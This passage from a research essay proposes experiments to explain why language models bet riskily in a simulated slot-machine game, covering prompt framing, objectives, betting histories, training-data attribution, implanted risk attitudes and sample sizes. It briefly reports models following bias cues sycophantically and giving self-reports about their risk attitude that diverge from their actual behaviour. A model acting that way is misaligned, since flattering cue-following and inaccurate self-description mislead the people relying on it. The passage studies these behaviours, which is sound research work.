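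Evidence on where other biases come from is mixed. *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) reports that most base models rarely follow cues meant to bias their answers, and concludes that post-training largely shapes the tendency to follow them. But Itzhak and colleagues found that pretraining mattered more than the choice of instruction data. Both could be right if, as they suggest, tuning brings out biases that are latent after pretraining.

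A fair comparison is difficult because base models haven't learned to answer questions. A base model might continue the list of past rounds, which would look like compulsive betting, or write something that isn't a decision. The program that Lee and colleagues used for GPT-4o-mini counted unreadable replies as stopping, which would make a base model look cautious. A better test would compare the probabilities that each version gives to "bet" and "stop" at the same point in the same prompt.

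If the base model already made risky bets, that would be evidence against rewards as the original source. The human-text explanation would be hard to defend if risky betting appeared only after reward training, unless that training had brought out a hidden bias. Risky betting could also appear after supervised fine-tuning, which *Mind the (DH) Gap!* suggests as a source of differences between models.

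### The same payoffs without a casino

This design changes only the wording of the prompt. One version describes bets on a slot machine in a casino. The other describes a process into which the model can put any amount from $5 up to its balance, with a 30% chance of getting back three times that amount and otherwise getting nothing. Researchers would then compare how much the model stakes and how often it goes bankrupt under each version.

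A large fall in risky betting would favour the story version of the human-text explanation and count against a tendency that is stable across wordings. If risky betting did not change, that would count against the story version but would not rule out any of the other explanations.

*Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) tested the effect of wording by comparing choices described as gains with choices described as losses. With no information cards available, all six models chose the safe option less often under the loss wording, by 27 to 79 percentage points. The gap was 27 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 60 for GPT-4o-mini, the two models that also played the slot machine. With four cards available, Gemini's gap shrank to 7 points, but GPT-4o-mini's rose to 66.

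These results are a reason not to assume that models ignore how a gamble is described. But a model could be sensitive to whether outcomes are worded as gains or losses and not to whether the gamble is set in a casino, or the reverse.

Testing only one version of a problem could also mislead researchers, because the model may have memorised its wording. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) tested a model called Jev on an original framing problem and an edited version. The loss wording raised the probability of the risky option by about 34 percentage points in the original but lowered it by about 11 points in the edited version.

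The casino test therefore needs several casino wordings and several non-casino wordings. Financial language wouldn't be a neutral substitute because it may suggest that money usually grows over time. Descriptions of an abstract process would avoid this, though they may be harder for small models to follow.

### Changing the objective

Researchers could tell the model to maximise its average final balance, to reach $200, or to avoid losing everything, and compare its bets with the best strategy for each objective. On the original slot machine, the average-balance and avoid-ruin objectives both recommend stopping at once. A second, favourable machine that pays four times the stake would separate them. In a game of up to 1,000 rounds, the best strategies are:

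| Objective | Losing machine (pays 3 times the stake) | Favourable machine (pays 4 times the stake) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average balance | Stop at once | Stake everything in every round |
| Reach $200 from $100 | Large bets, starting with $50 | Small bets |
| Avoid losing everything | Stop at once | Stop, or stop before the money runs out |

Reaching a target is the most informative objective because the best bet size depends on whether the machine favours the player. Bold play is best on the losing machine. On the favourable one, it succeeds only about 59% of the time, compared with about 93% for $5 bets, because smaller bets make the game longer and give the player's advantage time to build up.

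A model that pursues the target well should switch from large bets to small ones when the machine's odds become favourable. A model with a strong preference for risk should make large bets whether or not the odds are favourable. A model copying a gambler has no obvious reason to switch.

Different sequences of bets can be equally good, so the best measure is how much the model's bets lower its chance of success compared with the best strategy. On the losing machine, for example, always staking $10 lowers that chance by about 19 percentage points compared with bold play.

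Poor results could mean only that the calculation was too hard. Researchers could repeat the test with a table showing the chance of success for each stake. If the model then bet well, miscalculation would be the likely cause. If its bets did not follow the table, the problem would be a failure to act on the answer. Lee and colleagues' instruction about expected value was a rough version of this test.

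### The same balance with a different history

In an ordinary game, a loss lowers the balance as well as adding to a losing streak, so it's hard to tell which of the two affects the next bet. Researchers can separate them by writing the history themselves. Suppose the player starts with $100 and stakes $10 six times:

- Win, win, loss, loss, loss, loss: the balance goes to $140 and back down to $100.
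- Loss, loss, loss, loss, win, win: the balance falls to $60 and returns to $100.

Both histories have the same bets, number of wins and final balance, so the order of wins and losses shouldn't affect a player who knows the odds or wants to reach a fixed target. A player who expects a streak to continue should bet more after the second history, and one who thinks a win is due should bet more after the first.

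Testing for loss chasing requires a separate comparison because neither history leaves the player behind overall. Both prompts could show a current balance of $60 and no past rounds. One would give the starting balance as $100 and the other as $60. A higher bet in the $100 version would suggest that the model is trying to win back the missing $40. Researchers would have to give both versions the same target, or the model might choose a higher one in the $100 version.

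An experiment by Lee and colleagues suggests that losses affect betting. With a maximum stake of $70, Llama 3.1 8B went bankrupt in 5% of games when it chose a stake once and had to keep it, and in 85% when it could choose again each round. After its first loss, it bet again 45% of the time when the stake was fixed and every time when it could change the stake. But the prompts also differed. The model only had to decide whether to continue when the stake was fixed, but also had to name an amount when it could change the stake. The experiment also didn't vary the betting history independently of the balance.

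An artificial history has its own drawbacks because the model didn't make the earlier bets, and seeing six stakes of $10 might encourage it to write "$10" again. The original prompt also counts consecutive losses, which draws attention to them. Researchers should vary the past stakes and leave the count out of some prompts.

If the order of wins and losses made no difference, beliefs about streaks would be an unlikely cause of the risky betting. If the order mattered only in a casino setting, that would support the story version. If it had the same effect in several settings, that would suggest a more general tendency.

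### Tracing a bet back to its training text

Training-data attribution estimates which training passages made an output more likely. One common approach uses

influence of a passage ≈ g(bet) · H⁻¹ · g(passage)

where g(passage) is the change to the model's parameters that would make the passage more likely, and g(bet) is the change that would make the model favour a bet over stopping. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sensitive the model's training error is to different parameter changes. A passage scores highly if learning it would also push the model towards betting.

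High scores for gambling memoirs would support the human-text explanation, especially if the same passages scored highly for bets in games without casino words. High scores for post-training examples would point to post-training as the source.

The method requires the training data, which the developers of the six models tested on slot machines haven't released. Researchers would have to use an open model such as OLMo. Even then, the scores only approximate the effect of small changes to the training text, and a habit learned from millions of passages may have no clear source. A passage can also score highly just because it contains words such as "bet" and "casino". The strongest check is to retrain the model without the top-scoring passages, which is a more targeted version of the pretraining experiment.

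### Implanting an attitude to risk

Researchers could train a model to be risk-averse or risk-loving and then have it play the slot machine. Because they would already know its attitude to risk, they could check whether its bets reflect it. If a model trained to like risk in lotteries bet just like one without that training, either the slot machine would be a poor test of general risk attitudes or the training would have worked only for lotteries.

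*Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* provides an attitude that is precise enough to test. Its models learn to value x dollars as

u(x) = −e^(−0.01x)

which makes an even chance of $100 or nothing worth about $38. A player with this attitude should stop at once on the losing machine. On the favourable machine, a stake of s dollars gains 3s with a 30% chance and otherwise loses s. For a single bet, the best stake is

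s = ln(0.9 / 0.7) / 0.04 ≈ $6.28

whatever the balance. A model that learned the attitude correctly would bet about $6, while one that learned only to avoid gambling would stop on both machines.

Published tests show that this difference matters. On two Qwen models, the best character-trained versions made the intended choice in 90% and 95% of cases when the researchers changed the question format, compared with 46–57% for models trained on worked examples or preferred answers. The advantage disappeared on the two Gemma models. When the researchers removed the menu of options, the models trained on examples or preferred answers often put their whole budget into the gamble, despite training meant to make them risk-averse. The larger Gemma model instead refused even the favourable gambles that its training should have led it to accept. All four character-trained models also showed a stronger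 preference for immediate rewards, a side effect that could change how they bet.

Asking a model about its attitude to risk isn't enough to check that the training worked. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes earlier research in which models fine-tuned to make risky choices accurately called themselves risk-seeking. But in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) steered four models, including Llama 3.1 8B, and found that self-reports can change while behaviour stays the same. Directions based on descriptions of personality changed the models' questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 tests but their behaviour in none of 40.

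Steering the models along directions based on their own choices changed their behaviour in all 16 tests. However, only 7% of the effect remained when the researchers switched between a card game and a balloon-inflating task. Steering isn't the same as training, but the result suggests that researchers should test an attitude implanted by training in several games before treating it as general.

These experiments show that training can make a model like risk, but they don't show why an ordinary model bets as it does. An ordinary model might make the same bets because it has a target to reach or makes a calculation error.

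### Why more games can't replace more models

Suppose one prompt leads to bankruptcy in 35% of games and another in 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of games needed for each prompt is

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.275 × 0.725) + 0.84 × √(0.35 × 0.65 + 0.20 × 0.80)]² / (0.35 − 0.20)² ≈ 138

where 0.275 is the average of the two rates. Lee and colleagues used 50 games per model and betting type at each cap (the largest stake allowed in a round) when they compared fixed and variable betting. With 50 games, the chance of detecting this difference is only about 39%. The rates would have to be about 20% and 46% for an 80% chance.

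Many of the differences in bankruptcy rate were large enough to detect anyway, such as 12% against 66% for Gemini with a $30 cap. But with a $10 cap, Gemini went bankrupt in 8% of games under fixed betting and 16% under variable betting, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from −5 to 21 percentage points. So variable betting might have had no effect there, or a large one.

Running more games makes the estimate for one model and prompt more precise, but it doesn't show how much other models differ. In the investment game, the goal prompt raised bankruptcy by an average of 17 percentage points across six models, with effects from 0.3 to 33 points. The published 95% interval for that average, 15.2 to 18.7, covers only chance variation between games played by these six models. If the six were a random sample of language models, the interval for the average effect across all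 models would be about 3 to 31. Ten times as many games would shrink the published interval but barely change the wider one.

The same problem applies to prompts. Gemini went bankrupt more often under variable betting at every cap when the prompt included all five additions, but less often at two of the four caps with the base prompt. Thousands more games with the longer prompt wouldn't have revealed this.

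The pretraining experiment needs several training runs for each version of the text. With only one run of each, ten thousand games could show that the two models bet differently, but not whether the missing gambling text or random variation in training caused the difference. The results from Tice and colleagues have the same uncertainty, because their error bars cover eight wordings of the questions rather than repeated training runs.

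With 2,760 games, researchers could run ten comparisons of 138 games per arm, each with a different model or wording. This would teach us more about language models in general than one comparison of 1,380 games per arm with a single model and prompt.
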